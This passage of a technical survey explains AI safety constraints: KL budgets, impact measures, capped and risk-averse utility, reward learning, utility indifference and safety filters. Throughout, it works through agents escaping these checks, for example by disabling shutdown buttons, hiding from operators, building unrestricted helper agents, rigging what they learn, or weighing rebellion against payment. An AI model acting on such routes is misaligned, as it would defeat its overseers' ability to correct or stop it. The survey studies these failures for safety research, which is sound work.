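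In practice, developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward instead of imposing a budget. This is common in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, a network trained on people's judgements. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the optimal policy is the base policy with each response's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, no response can become more than e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as under the base policy. There is no such limit if rewards are unbounded.

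### Closeness to a learned copy

The base policy is usually a model that has learned to predict what trusted people do, and rarely the trusted agent itself. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this difference can make the budget ineffective.

Suppose a trusted operator never deletes backups, but a model of the operator gives deletion a probability of 1 in 1,000 because the training data were too limited to rule it out. The model is excellent by the usual measure, since the operator's KL divergence from it is only 0.001 nats. But an agent with a budget of 2.76 nats from the model can delete the backups half the time, which makes its divergence from the operator infinite. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so limiting the agent's divergence from the model doesn't limit its divergence from the operator, even when the operator's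 divergence from the model is small.

Their main theorem concerns an idealized predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about the operator and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Pick a simple event that has never happened before.
2. For each hypothesis about the operator, write a second one that makes identical predictions until the event and then switches to pursuing near-maximal reward.
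3. The second program is longer only by the code for the switch, so its starting weight is smaller only by a fixed factor.
4. Past data can't separate the two, because they have agreed about everything so far.

The predictor must therefore assign some probability to the operator starting to maximize reward after the event, and the agent can exploit that. If the switch takes 100 extra bits to describe, following the new policy for the rest of the agent's life uses at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69 nats, of its allowance. An average allowance of 0.01 nats per step adds up to that much in about 7,000 steps.

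More training data barely helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to how self-driving cars keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

No real model is this idealized predictor, so they also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher and Mixtral played the student. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. The agent used most of the budget early on to establish this pattern, and staying silent after that used very little. With 10 nats, it learned to do this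 only partly. A separate language model preferred the original Mixtral's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

Making conversations longer with the same total budget lowered the divergence per token, but empty messages became more frequent with the 20-nat budget and stayed about as frequent with the 10-nat budget. Low divergence per token is therefore poor evidence of normal behaviour. The experiment supports the claim that agents can push a predictive model into simple, unhuman patterns with little total divergence. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether near-maximal reward comes from simple policies. The model is also several generations old.

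Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic base policy, which keeps a set of plausible models of the operator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give deletion probabilities of 0.001, 0.0005 and 0, the base policy gives it 0, and no finite budget permits it. The lowest probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the agent asks a human for help. As long as the set includes the true model, an agent that stays within a given budget of the pessimistic policy also stays within that budget of the operator. They couldn't test the policy because nobody knew how to compute it for realistic systems.

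### Rare responses with huge rewards

A KL budget can also fail when the base policy is exactly right but the reward is wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as the true value plus an error, and show that the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

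Suppose an agent copies the base policy almost always, but occasionally gives a response whose error exceeds t. If it does this with probability 10/t, its average reward rises by at least about 10. The cost depends on how rare such responses were to begin with:

| Error exceeds | New probability | Cost if base probability is 1/t³ (heavy tail) | Cost if base probability is e^−t (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
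| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 nats | 10.0 nats |

If the errors in the measured reward are heavy-tailed, the agent can raise that reward while making the penalty as small as it likes, and true value stays about the same as under the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper bound, relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit.

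"Catastrophic" refers to the failure to gain anything, since an agent that matches the base policy 99.99% of the time is mostly harmless if the base policy is. But by the same arithmetic, if the harm from rare responses is heavy-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence from the base policy can cause enormous expected harm. In the second row, the probability of the heavy-tailed event rises from 1 in 10^15 to 1 in 10,000 with a divergence of 0.0024 nats. A 0.01-quantilizer could raise it only to 1 in 10^13.

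Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one set of random texts gave an ambiguous result. They also searched for texts that the larger model would score highly. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would have required a departure of 13.35 nats from the baseline and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. Both models were small even for 2024, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

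Light-tailed errors don't guarantee a good result either. Earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues found that optimizing a reward model too hard lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true value aren't independent in practice, so the responses with the largest errors also tend to be bad. A bounded reward would prevent the heavy-tailed failure, but it can misstate the goal. A trading agent, for instance, has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if both receive the lowest possible reward.

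### Attainable utility preservation

Some harmful actions are hard to list in advance but have something in common, which is that they close off options. A broken machine gets in the way of every goal that needs the machine. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use this to penalize side effects without naming them. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and estimates how well it could achieve each one. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total future reward the agent could earn for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards discounted. Then

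penalty = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

scale = sum over i of Qᵢ(s, do nothing)

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ scale.

Suppose the agent could earn 10, 6 and 4 on three auxiliary goals if it did nothing now. Breaking a machine would change these to 10, 1 and 4. The penalty is 5 and the scale is 20, so with λ = 0.67 the agent loses about 0.17 of reward. It will break the machine only if doing so gains more than that on the task.

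The formula penalizes increases as well as decreases in what the agent could achieve, even though greater capability may seem harmless. Turner and colleagues explain why with the example of an agent that expects its operators to shut it down. Hiding from them would increase what the agent could achieve, because it could achieve nothing once shut down. A penalty on decreases alone would not discourage the agent from hiding.

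The choice of baseline also affects the agent's incentives. Comparing the world with its starting state penalizes the agent for changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Comparing it with a world in which the agent never acted can encourage the agent to undo its own work. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have been destroyed if the robot had never acted. AUP instead compares each action with doing nothing at that step.

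This stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. Suppose operators will switch an agent off unless it disables the switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. With a discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. If the agent does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, which is worth 249. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately is therefore only 1, even though the agent would be switched off if it never did so. Simulating several steps of inaction after each choice and comparing the results fixes this, but requires a good model of the environment.

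### Gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grids. In four of them, the agent could earn its reward with or without a side effect, such as bumping into a person or pushing a crate into a corner it couldn't be moved out of. In the fifth, the agent could reach the goal only by disabling an off-switch, so the best outcome was to accept shutdown and earn nothing. The auxiliary goals were random and unrelated to the side effects, and five of them were enough in the crate test. The version that learned by trial and error, without a model, failed the off-switch test for the reason given above.

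Setting the weight λ too high can keep the agent from finishing its task. Reaching the goal ended the run, after which the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals, so the penalty equalled the scale. The adjusted reward for finishing was then 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finished.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moves to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent had to build or remove certain patterns, and the side-effect score measured damage to green patterns, which did not affect its reward. Its single auxiliary goal came from a network that compressed each view of the game into one number. The paper compares this agent with one trained using PPO, a standard training method, without any penalty.

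| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Task reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Building patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Removing patterns | About 75% | About the same |

A cruder penalty on every changed cell caused fewer side effects than AUP in the last two tasks, where little changed on its own. But when cells appeared at random, the agent with the cruder penalty usually wandered and earned nothing. The results for AUP are encouraging because it was given no information about what the green patterns were, though its agent still did a fair amount of damage. Adding auxiliary goals also did not help in the way the grids had suggested, and at high penalty weights the AUP agent stopped moving.

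*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller language models, and sets the weight λ by adjusting it during use. If the target is one violation in 20 actions, each violation raises λ by 19 times as much as a safe action lowers it. Violation rates came close to their targets in tests on coding tasks and text-based games. The guarantee applies only on average, like those for constrained decision processes, and it holds only if somebody notices the violations.

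### A helper that keeps the measurement steady

Stuart Armstrong raised the best-known objection to AUP in 2020, in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. The penalty measures what one agent can achieve, so the agent can build a second one to do the work.

Suppose the first agent could earn 10 on an auxiliary goal by doing nothing now. It builds a helper that pursues the main task without restraint but keeps the amount the first agent can earn at exactly 10. The helper restricts the first agent when its own activities would raise that figure, for example by locking a door or taking away a tool, and assists it when they would lower the figure. Because the figure stays the same, the first agent can do nothing forever without penalty while the helper takes over the building. Armstrong's *Appendix* on how a helper could become powerful adds that a powerful helper has many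 ways to keep the first agent's expected rewards fixed, and that the method also works when the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted.

The trick works only if the first step, building the helper, does not itself change what the first agent can achieve, so the helper has to be committed to balancing the figures from the moment it exists. How hard that is depends on the environment and the auxiliary goals.

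Turner accepted that an agent could avoid a penalty based on random auxiliary goals by holding their values constant. Turner proposed using the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal and penalizing gains in its ability to achieve it, arguing that an agent can't become better at its task while its measured ability at that task stays the same. For example, building a helper that pursues the task should raise the agent's own expected reward on it, so the agent should be penalized.

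Other researchers replied that this version gives up the main benefit of the original. For example, an agent tasked with designing viruses would be penalized for reading a biology textbook, because that would make it better at the task. It might not be penalized for letting a virus escape and start a pandemic, because that might not affect its ability to design viruses. They also pointed out that the new version had been tested only in the off-switch grid. Turner agreed that it was unsuitable for side effects like those in SafeLife, but defended it as a starting point for the separate problem of highly capable systems that seek power.

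### What each method has to trust

| | What the designer must trust | Harm that can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | That the base policy's average harm is low, counting its rarest actions | Disasters that the base policy already risks, and harm that builds up over many separate choices |
| KL budget | That the base policy makes harmful runs extremely unlikely, and that the reward has no extreme errors | Rare runs that become common because they earn a high reward |
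| AUP | The agent's estimates of its own abilities, and auxiliary goals that depend on what people value | Harm that leaves those abilities unchanged, including harm done through a helper |

A designer can check a base policy by sampling from it, but detecting rare actions takes many samples. If three million samples contain no disaster, the designer can be about 95% confident that disasters happen less than once in a million actions. Given that rate, a 0.01-quantilizer would have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster on a single decision. A KL budget of 4.61 nats, equal to the quantilizer's divergence from the base policy, would allow a chance as high as 38%. Both limits hold only in situations like those the designer sampled, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem concerns new ones.

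AUP needs no trusted policy beyond the option of doing nothing, which helps when nobody has a good model of safe behaviour. But it can't protect anything that the auxiliary goals don't depend on. If the agent could pursue all of those goals equally well without the user's backups, deleting the backups incurs no penalty.

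## Capped utility and goals whose expected change is zero

Limits on departure from a baseline restrict how an agent pursues its goals. Some designers constrain the goals instead. They may cap how much the agent can value any outcome, so that it has little to gain from drastic action. If the agent learns its goals from people, designers may require that it can't expect its actions to change what it learns.

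### Why a cap doesn't make an agent stop

Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if at least 100 units of some product exist and 0 otherwise. A trillion units are then worth no more to it than 100, so we might expect it to make 100 and stop.

But the agent may have miscounted. If it is 99% sure that it has 100 units, its expected utility is 0.99. A recount with better instruments might raise its confidence to 0.999, which adds 0.009. If the agent values nothing else, using resources doesn't lower its utility, so it will recount even if this takes every free resource within reach. Another recount might raise its confidence to 0.9999, which adds 0.0009. The gains keep shrinking but never reach zero, so the agent has no reason to stop.

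The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the version that *Superintelligence 12* summarizes, the agent wants only ten paperclips and keeps trying to become more certain that it has them. Arbital's *Mild optimization* states more generally that an agent will use all the energy it can get if a little more energy always slightly improves its prospects. A cap on utility doesn't prevent this, because it limits the value of an outcome, while the agent is trying to raise the outcome's probability.

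If each recount lowered the agent's utility by 0.001, only the first would be worthwhile, so the agent would stop there. But the designer would then have to set a penalty for everything the agent might use, and we have seen from Ethereum's prices how hard it is to keep such values right.

Another option is to let the agent accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. Arbital points out that this permits the agent to stop early but doesn't require it to, since a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also passes. A plan to build a second agent that maximizes without restraint passes too.

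### Giving the agent something to lose

A cap does change which risks are worth taking. Suppose seizing resources for the recount has a probability f of provoking people into destroying the units. The agent's expected utility becomes (1 − f) × 0.999, which is more than 0.99 only if f is below about 0.9%. An agent with uncapped utility might accept a 99% chance of failure if the utility of success were large enough.

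Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) turns this into a safety proposal. Companies would train AIs to place steeply diminishing value on money and computing power, and would then pay them for their work. The suggested utility of having w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

This utility is 0 at $0, 0.63 at $100 and 0.993 at $500, and it never quite reaches 1. The AI's final goal could be almost anything, including making paperclips, as long as it values resources in this way.

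Suppose such an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. Success would bring it practically unlimited resources and failure would leave it with nothing, so rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that its developers will pay the x dollars they promised. It prefers to cooperate if 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) is more than 0.5, which takes an offer of $394. In general, if p is the chance of payment and q the chance of a successful rebellion, the offer has to exceed 100 × ln(p/(p − q)) dollars.

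| Chance of payment | Chance of successful rebellion | Smallest sufficient offer, in whole dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | $82 |
| 51% | 50% | $394 |
| 50.01% | 50% | $852 |
| 50% | 50% | No offer is enough |

If the AI's utility rose in proportion to its resources, the developers would have to offer it more than half the universe. Paid as a wage, $394 is about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year.

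### When the deal works

The main condition, in the last row of the table, is that the AI must consider payment more likely than a successful rebellion. Forethought accepts that this will fail for extremely powerful AIs, and hopes that weaker AIs can be paid to help align the more powerful ones. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that if AIs were offered payment, only those sure of winning would rebel, so no failed attempts would serve as warnings. The reply was that an AI paid to reveal its own misalignment would provide a similar warning without the damage.

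The AI must also stand to lose the payment by rebelling. Suppose its developers give it $1,000 in advance and can't take the money back. Its utility is then already 0.99995, so a 50% chance of unlimited resources adds only about 0.00002. But the AI has no further payments to lose, so it still gains by trying to rebel, and Bostrom's argument applies again. A continuing wage avoids this. With this utility function, already having $1,000 shrinks the gains from wages and from rebellion by the same factor, so the AI makes the same choice however much money it already has.

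Even slight risk aversion could be enough to make cooperation practical. If the coefficient in the formula were 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the necessary offer would rise to about $3.94 million, which Forethought still considers affordable for a very capable AI. But too much risk aversion can make the AI choose theft. With a coefficient of 0.1, it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

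The utility function has a ceiling but no floor, and losses count for more and more as they grow. An AI that valued human welfare this way might refuse a very beneficial instruction because it slightly raised the risk of disaster. Forethought says such an AI might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. Payment reduces this problem if the AI could use the money to soften a catastrophe. Suppose it expects to soften 90% of the catastrophes that occur. If obeying an instruction makes catastrophe k times as likely, the risk of an unsoftened catastrophe is then 0.1k times the original risk, so the AI will tolerate any k below 10. Forethought still advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with the unconstrained pursuit of welfare.

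The weakest point of this approach is that caution learned on small gambles might not hold when the prize is world takeover. Developers could train on prizes under $1,000 and test on prizes up to $100,000, but they can't safely offer a real chance of takeover. Forethought cites early experiments in which risk aversion carried over substantially but imperfectly from low stakes to astronomical ones. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tries to instil the same utility function through a constitution, a short set of first-person statements about the model's attitude to risk and resources. The versions of the constitution differ in whether they state values or procedures, and in how many worked gambles they include.

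Under the o(C) test, a cap on utility excludes no actions, because every action would be the best choice under some set of beliefs. The benefit of a cap is that an agent that isn't sure of winning gives up less by cooperating.

### Conservation of expected evidence

A cap leaves the agent with one fixed goal, but many agents learn their goals from people's answers, ratings or corrections. An agent that can influence those people might steer itself towards a goal that is easy to achieve. The proposed safeguard is based on conservation of expected evidence, the rule that a coherent agent's expected future belief equals its present belief.

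Suppose an agent assigns a 30% probability to some backups no longer being needed. It plans to ask a colleague, who says "not needed" 90% of the time when the backups are not needed and 20% of the time when they are.

| Colleague's answer | Probability of this answer | Agent's belief afterwards that the backups are not needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Not needed" | 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 | 0.27 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 0.659 |
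| "Needed" | 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.59 | 0.03 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 0.051 |

The average of the two later beliefs, weighted by how likely each answer is, is 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.30. The same cancellation happens for any claim H and any evidence E:

P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H).

The agent's belief is certain to change here, but the expected change is zero. So an agent can't choose a question that will, on average, make it more confident that the backups are not needed.

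*Cake or death* makes it a design requirement that, for every action and every possible goal, the expected probability that the goal is correct equals its present probability. Beliefs meet this requirement automatically if the agent follows the laws of probability, but learned goals may not, because the designer decides how each answer the agent receives changes the goal. Without the requirement, an agent can get itself an easier goal by choosing to ask only the questions that lead to one.

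### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops the idea with the example of a child choosing a career. The child asks one parent, and the answer, banker or doctor, becomes the child's goal. Being a banker is easier, so that goal earns a reward of 10 and the doctor goal earns 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, it chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask.

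It will even accept a loss to do so. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either goal. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1, even though asking the father would have been better under both goals.

Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a learning process might have:

- A process is unriggable if, at every point, the expected learned reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows from there.
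- A process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines the right goal, or the probability of each goal, and the agent only finds out which environment it is in.

An environment here is a full account of how the world would respond to the agent, including what each parent would answer. For an uninfluenceable process,

P(goal given history) = sum over environments of P(goal given environment) × P(environment given history).

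Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the agent's beliefs about its environment obey conservation of expected evidence. For instance, if the parents always agree, the agent learns the same fact whichever one it asks.

Not every unriggable process is uninfluenceable, but Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If we can describe the world with a large enough set of environments, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected learned reward after every complete history.

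### Tossing a coin instead of asking

Suppose an agent is undecided between goals A and B, with a 50% probability for each. It can ask its human, who is equally likely to say either, or toss a coin. Whichever it does first determines the goal it adopts.

The agent ends up with each goal half the time, whether it asks the human or tosses a coin. The expected goal is conserved, so the process is unriggable. But the agent can become certain of its goal by tossing the coin, without learning anything about the human, and it will do so if tossing is quicker than asking.

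The process is influenceable. In an environment where the human would say A and the coin would land on B, the right goal is A if asking reveals it and B if tossing does, so no assignment of goals to environments can satisfy both. This is the career example with all four combinations of the parents' answers equally likely and the coin in place of the father.

The problem doesn't show when the odds are even, but it appears once the set of environments includes some in which the human has left hints. Suppose the agent reads old messages that raise the chance of the human saying A to 90%. Asking then leads to A 90% of the time, but tossing the coin still leads to A half the time. The expected goal now depends on what the agent does, so the same rule is riggable. If A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 10, asking has an expected reward of 1.9 and tossing has 5.5, so the agent tosses.

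The theorem doesn't rescue the original version either. Here is its uninfluenceable counterpart, which uses mixtures of the two reward functions:

| Human would say | Coin would land on | Goal assigned to this environment |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1.5A − 0.5B |
| A | B | 0.5A + 0.5B |
| B | A | 0.5A + 0.5B |
| B | B | 1.5B − 0.5A |

If the human says A, the first two rows are equally likely, and their average is A. If the coin lands on A, the first and third rows are equally likely, and their average is also A. In this version the agent is learning facts about its environment, but the coin affects the goal as much as what the human says. How well uninfluenceable learning works therefore depends on which facts the designer chooses to determine the goal.

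Actions worse than tossing a coin also pass the test. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (Armstrong, 2016) lists several for an agent that considers two goals equally likely. The agent could build a robot that randomly rewires people to give one answer or the other, or one that predicts their answers and rewires them to say the opposite.

An agent can have a strong motive for such a reversal. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it wants its opponent to win. With or without the swap, it favours each colour half the time, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

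### Learning from what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues also give a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy and defines the right goal as the one the agent would have learned by following it. For example, an agent told to maximize whatever reward function somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. It gains nothing by tampering with the envelope if it is instead told to maximize what people would have written had they never switched the agent on.

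The test uses a small grid containing the two parents, money for a banker and a stethoscope for a doctor. A banker gets a reward of 10 for collecting the money, a doctor gets 1 for collecting the stethoscope, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer defines the right goal. The standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it reaches first.

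| What the parents would say | Standard agent's behaviour | Reward it expects | Reward under the right goal | Reward of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
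| Both banker or both doctor, equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the agent knows what its goal would become if it asked, so it avoids asking. In the third row, the process is unriggable, but the agent still loses more than half of its expected reward by asking the wrong parent. The grids are tiny and the agents knew the odds in advance, so the results illustrate the definitions but don't show how often a large model would behave this way.

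An uninfluenceable goal can also be harmful. If the instruction in the envelope from an hour ago is to free as much disk space as possible, the agent can't rig it, but may delete the user's backups to follow it. The designer can't easily correct the mistake because a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, as Armstrong and colleagues concede.

### Utility indifference

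The simplest way to correct an agent is to switch it off, but an agent that wants to finish its task has a reason to prevent that. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An AI that is not indifferent to the explosion can respond by taking control of the detonator or the person.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, work this out for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent takes an action a, somebody either presses the button or doesn't, and the agent acts again. Let N be its utility for the normal task and S its utility for shutting down properly. The combined utility is

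U = N if nobody presses the button

U = S + f(a) if somebody does,

with the compensating term

f(a) = E[N given no press, a] − E[S given a press, a].

If somebody presses the button, the agent's expected utility is E[S given a press, a] + f(a), which equals E[N given no press, a]. That is also its expected utility if nobody does. If the chance of a press is p, then

E[U given a] = p × E[N given no press, a] + (1 − p) × E[N given no press, a] = E[N given no press, a],

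and p drops out.

Suppose the normal task is worth 10, shutting down is worth 1, and there is a 30% chance that the shutdown button is pressed. Without compensation, the agent expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3. Disabling the button would subtract 1 from the 10 and leave it with 9, so it disables the button. Making shutdown worth 20 would give it a reason to provoke a press, perhaps by doing something alarming. With compensation of f = 9 after a press, the agent gets 10 whether or not the button is pressed, and disabling the button would leave it with 9. It still shuts down after a press, because it receives the 9 whatever it does next and shutting down adds 1.

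The compensation removes any reason to give up even a little utility just to make a press more or less likely, but it has to be accurate. If f were 8 in this example, the agent would expect a utility of 9.7, and it would gain by disabling the button even if doing so used up 0.2 utility. A rough value of f is good enough only when interfering with the button would use up a lot of utility.

Even an exact f leaves two problems. First, Soares and colleagues prove that, before anyone presses the button, the agent acts as if it were certain that nobody will. Second, the agent can gain by arranging for the button to be pressed when the outcome is bad. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. If it instead builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. E[N given no press] is then 10, and the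 compensation gives the agent 10 on tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin. Soares and colleagues think a different kind of counterfactual reasoning might fix this.

The other problem is harder. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machines, and making the machines obey the shutdown button lowers the agent's utility on the normal task by 0.1. If the machines don't obey the button, a shutdown will go very badly.

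| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore the button |
|---|---|---|
| Normal task, if nobody presses | 9.9 | 10 |
| Shutdown utility S, if somebody presses | 1 | −100 |
| Compensation f | 8.9 | 110 |
| Total, if somebody presses | 9.9 | 10 |

The agent chooses machines that ignore the button. The compensation grows to cover any damage, however large, so the agent won't accept a loss of even 0.1 to prevent it. For the same reason, when the agent creates other agents or rewrites its own code, it lets the button stop working if maintaining it is even slightly inconvenient.

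Soares and colleagues note that Armstrong's own version of the method avoids this failure but makes the agent act on false beliefs, which can lead it to take bad gambles. They doubt that a small repair would be enough, because compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown stops it from resisting the button but also makes it ignore the damage.

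## How the constraints are enforced and where enforcement fails

Utility indifference keeps an agent from resisting its shutdown button only if the agent has the utility function that the formula specifies. Every other constraint also needs a mechanism that makes the running agent obey it. A designer can build a constraint into the agent's architecture, restore it by projection after each step, have an outside monitor check it, or ask the agent to respect it and train the agent to comply.

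### Four places to enforce a constraint

| Place | Example | What the designer must trust | If the agent ignores the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Attention weights that always sum to 1 | That the running code matches the mathematics | It can't, but the constraint may leave every action possible |
| Projection | A filter that replaces an unsafe thrust with the nearest safe one | The definition of "safe", and that the filter runs every time | The filter changes the action, but not what the agent tries to do |
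| Outside monitor | A program that checks each payment against a list of rules | That every action passes through the monitor, and that the agent can't edit it | The monitor blocks the action or halts the agent, but can't undo earlier damage |
| Request and training | A prompt that tells the agent to use at most 10,000 tokens | That the training carries over to new situations | Nothing stops it |

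Building a constraint into an agent's architecture enforces it most firmly. The weights from a softmax head always sum to 1, though this doesn't restrict the agent's actions. A designer can restrict actions by leaving out tools. An agent with no tool for deleting files can't delete any, unless another tool, such as a command line, can also delete them.

An outside monitor can restrict an agent's actions without changing the model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, treat the language model as the attacker and assume it knows all the rules. Their system translates each intended action into logical formulas, and a solver rejects the action if the formulas conflict with the rules. In tests on money transfers, no attack succeeded, the monitor blocked no legitimate transfers, and the core check averaged 0.44 milliseconds. The guarantee assumes that every action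 must pass the monitor before reaching the outside world, and that the model can't alter the solver or the rules. It doesn't cover physical attacks on the monitor.

Asking an agent to obey a constraint is the weakest form of enforcement, but it has an effect. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that instructions against cheating lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

### Projecting unsafe actions onto safe ones

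Robotics offers the best evidence on the effects of constraining an agent's actions without changing its policy. Engineers place a safety filter between the policy, which proposes actions, and the motors. If a proposed action is outside the safe set, the filter replaces it with the nearest safe action.

Suppose a drone's thrust is safe at any value up to 5 units. The filter leaves a proposal of 3 unchanged but turns 6, 8 and 80 into 5. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. The three unsafe proposals earn the same reward, so training gives the policy no reason to prefer 6 to 80. If the best thrust is 3, a policy that starts at 8 may never find it, because 7 and 9 earn the same reward as 8. In an illustration with a simulated quadrotor, the policy was still proposing unsafe actions after 50 updates, although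 the best action was safe.

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of including the filter in training. One treats the filter as part of the environment, so the policy learns to act in a world where unsafe proposals do no harm. The other treats it as the last step of the policy and trains the network by passing gradients through it. They prove that, for one class of algorithms, both methods produce exactly the same network, so treating the filter as part of the policy makes the network itself no safer.

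The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter corrects an action. If the penalty is the square of the correction and the filter reduces any value above 5 to 5, proposing 8 lowers the reward by 9 and proposing 6 lowers it by 1, so training pushes the policy towards the safe set.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested whether controllers trained with a safety filter still obey constraints after the filter is removed. Their simulated quadrotor earned a reward of up to 250 for following a figure-eight path that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so following it perfectly meant breaking a constraint. They trained some controllers without a filter and others with a filter, a penalty for the filter's corrections and safe starting positions.

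| Training | Reward with the filter on | Reward with the filter off | Training steps that broke a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

No trained controller broke a constraint with the filter on, but all of them did with it off, although stronger penalties led to fewer violations. Controllers trained with a weak penalty had come to depend on the filter and could barely fly the path without it, while those trained with a strong penalty kept their performance but still broke constraints. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) reports a similar contrast for robots with a different kind of policy, which were in an unsafe state 56%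 of the time without a filter and had no violations with one.

Researchers disagree about whether a policy behind a safety filter needs to be safe on its own. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, want to be able to remove the filter, partly because it takes computing power at every step. They filter actions during training, reward the policy for proposing safe ones, and then run the policy alone. Their humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter, but the evidence for its safety is a set of successful tests rather than a check on every action.

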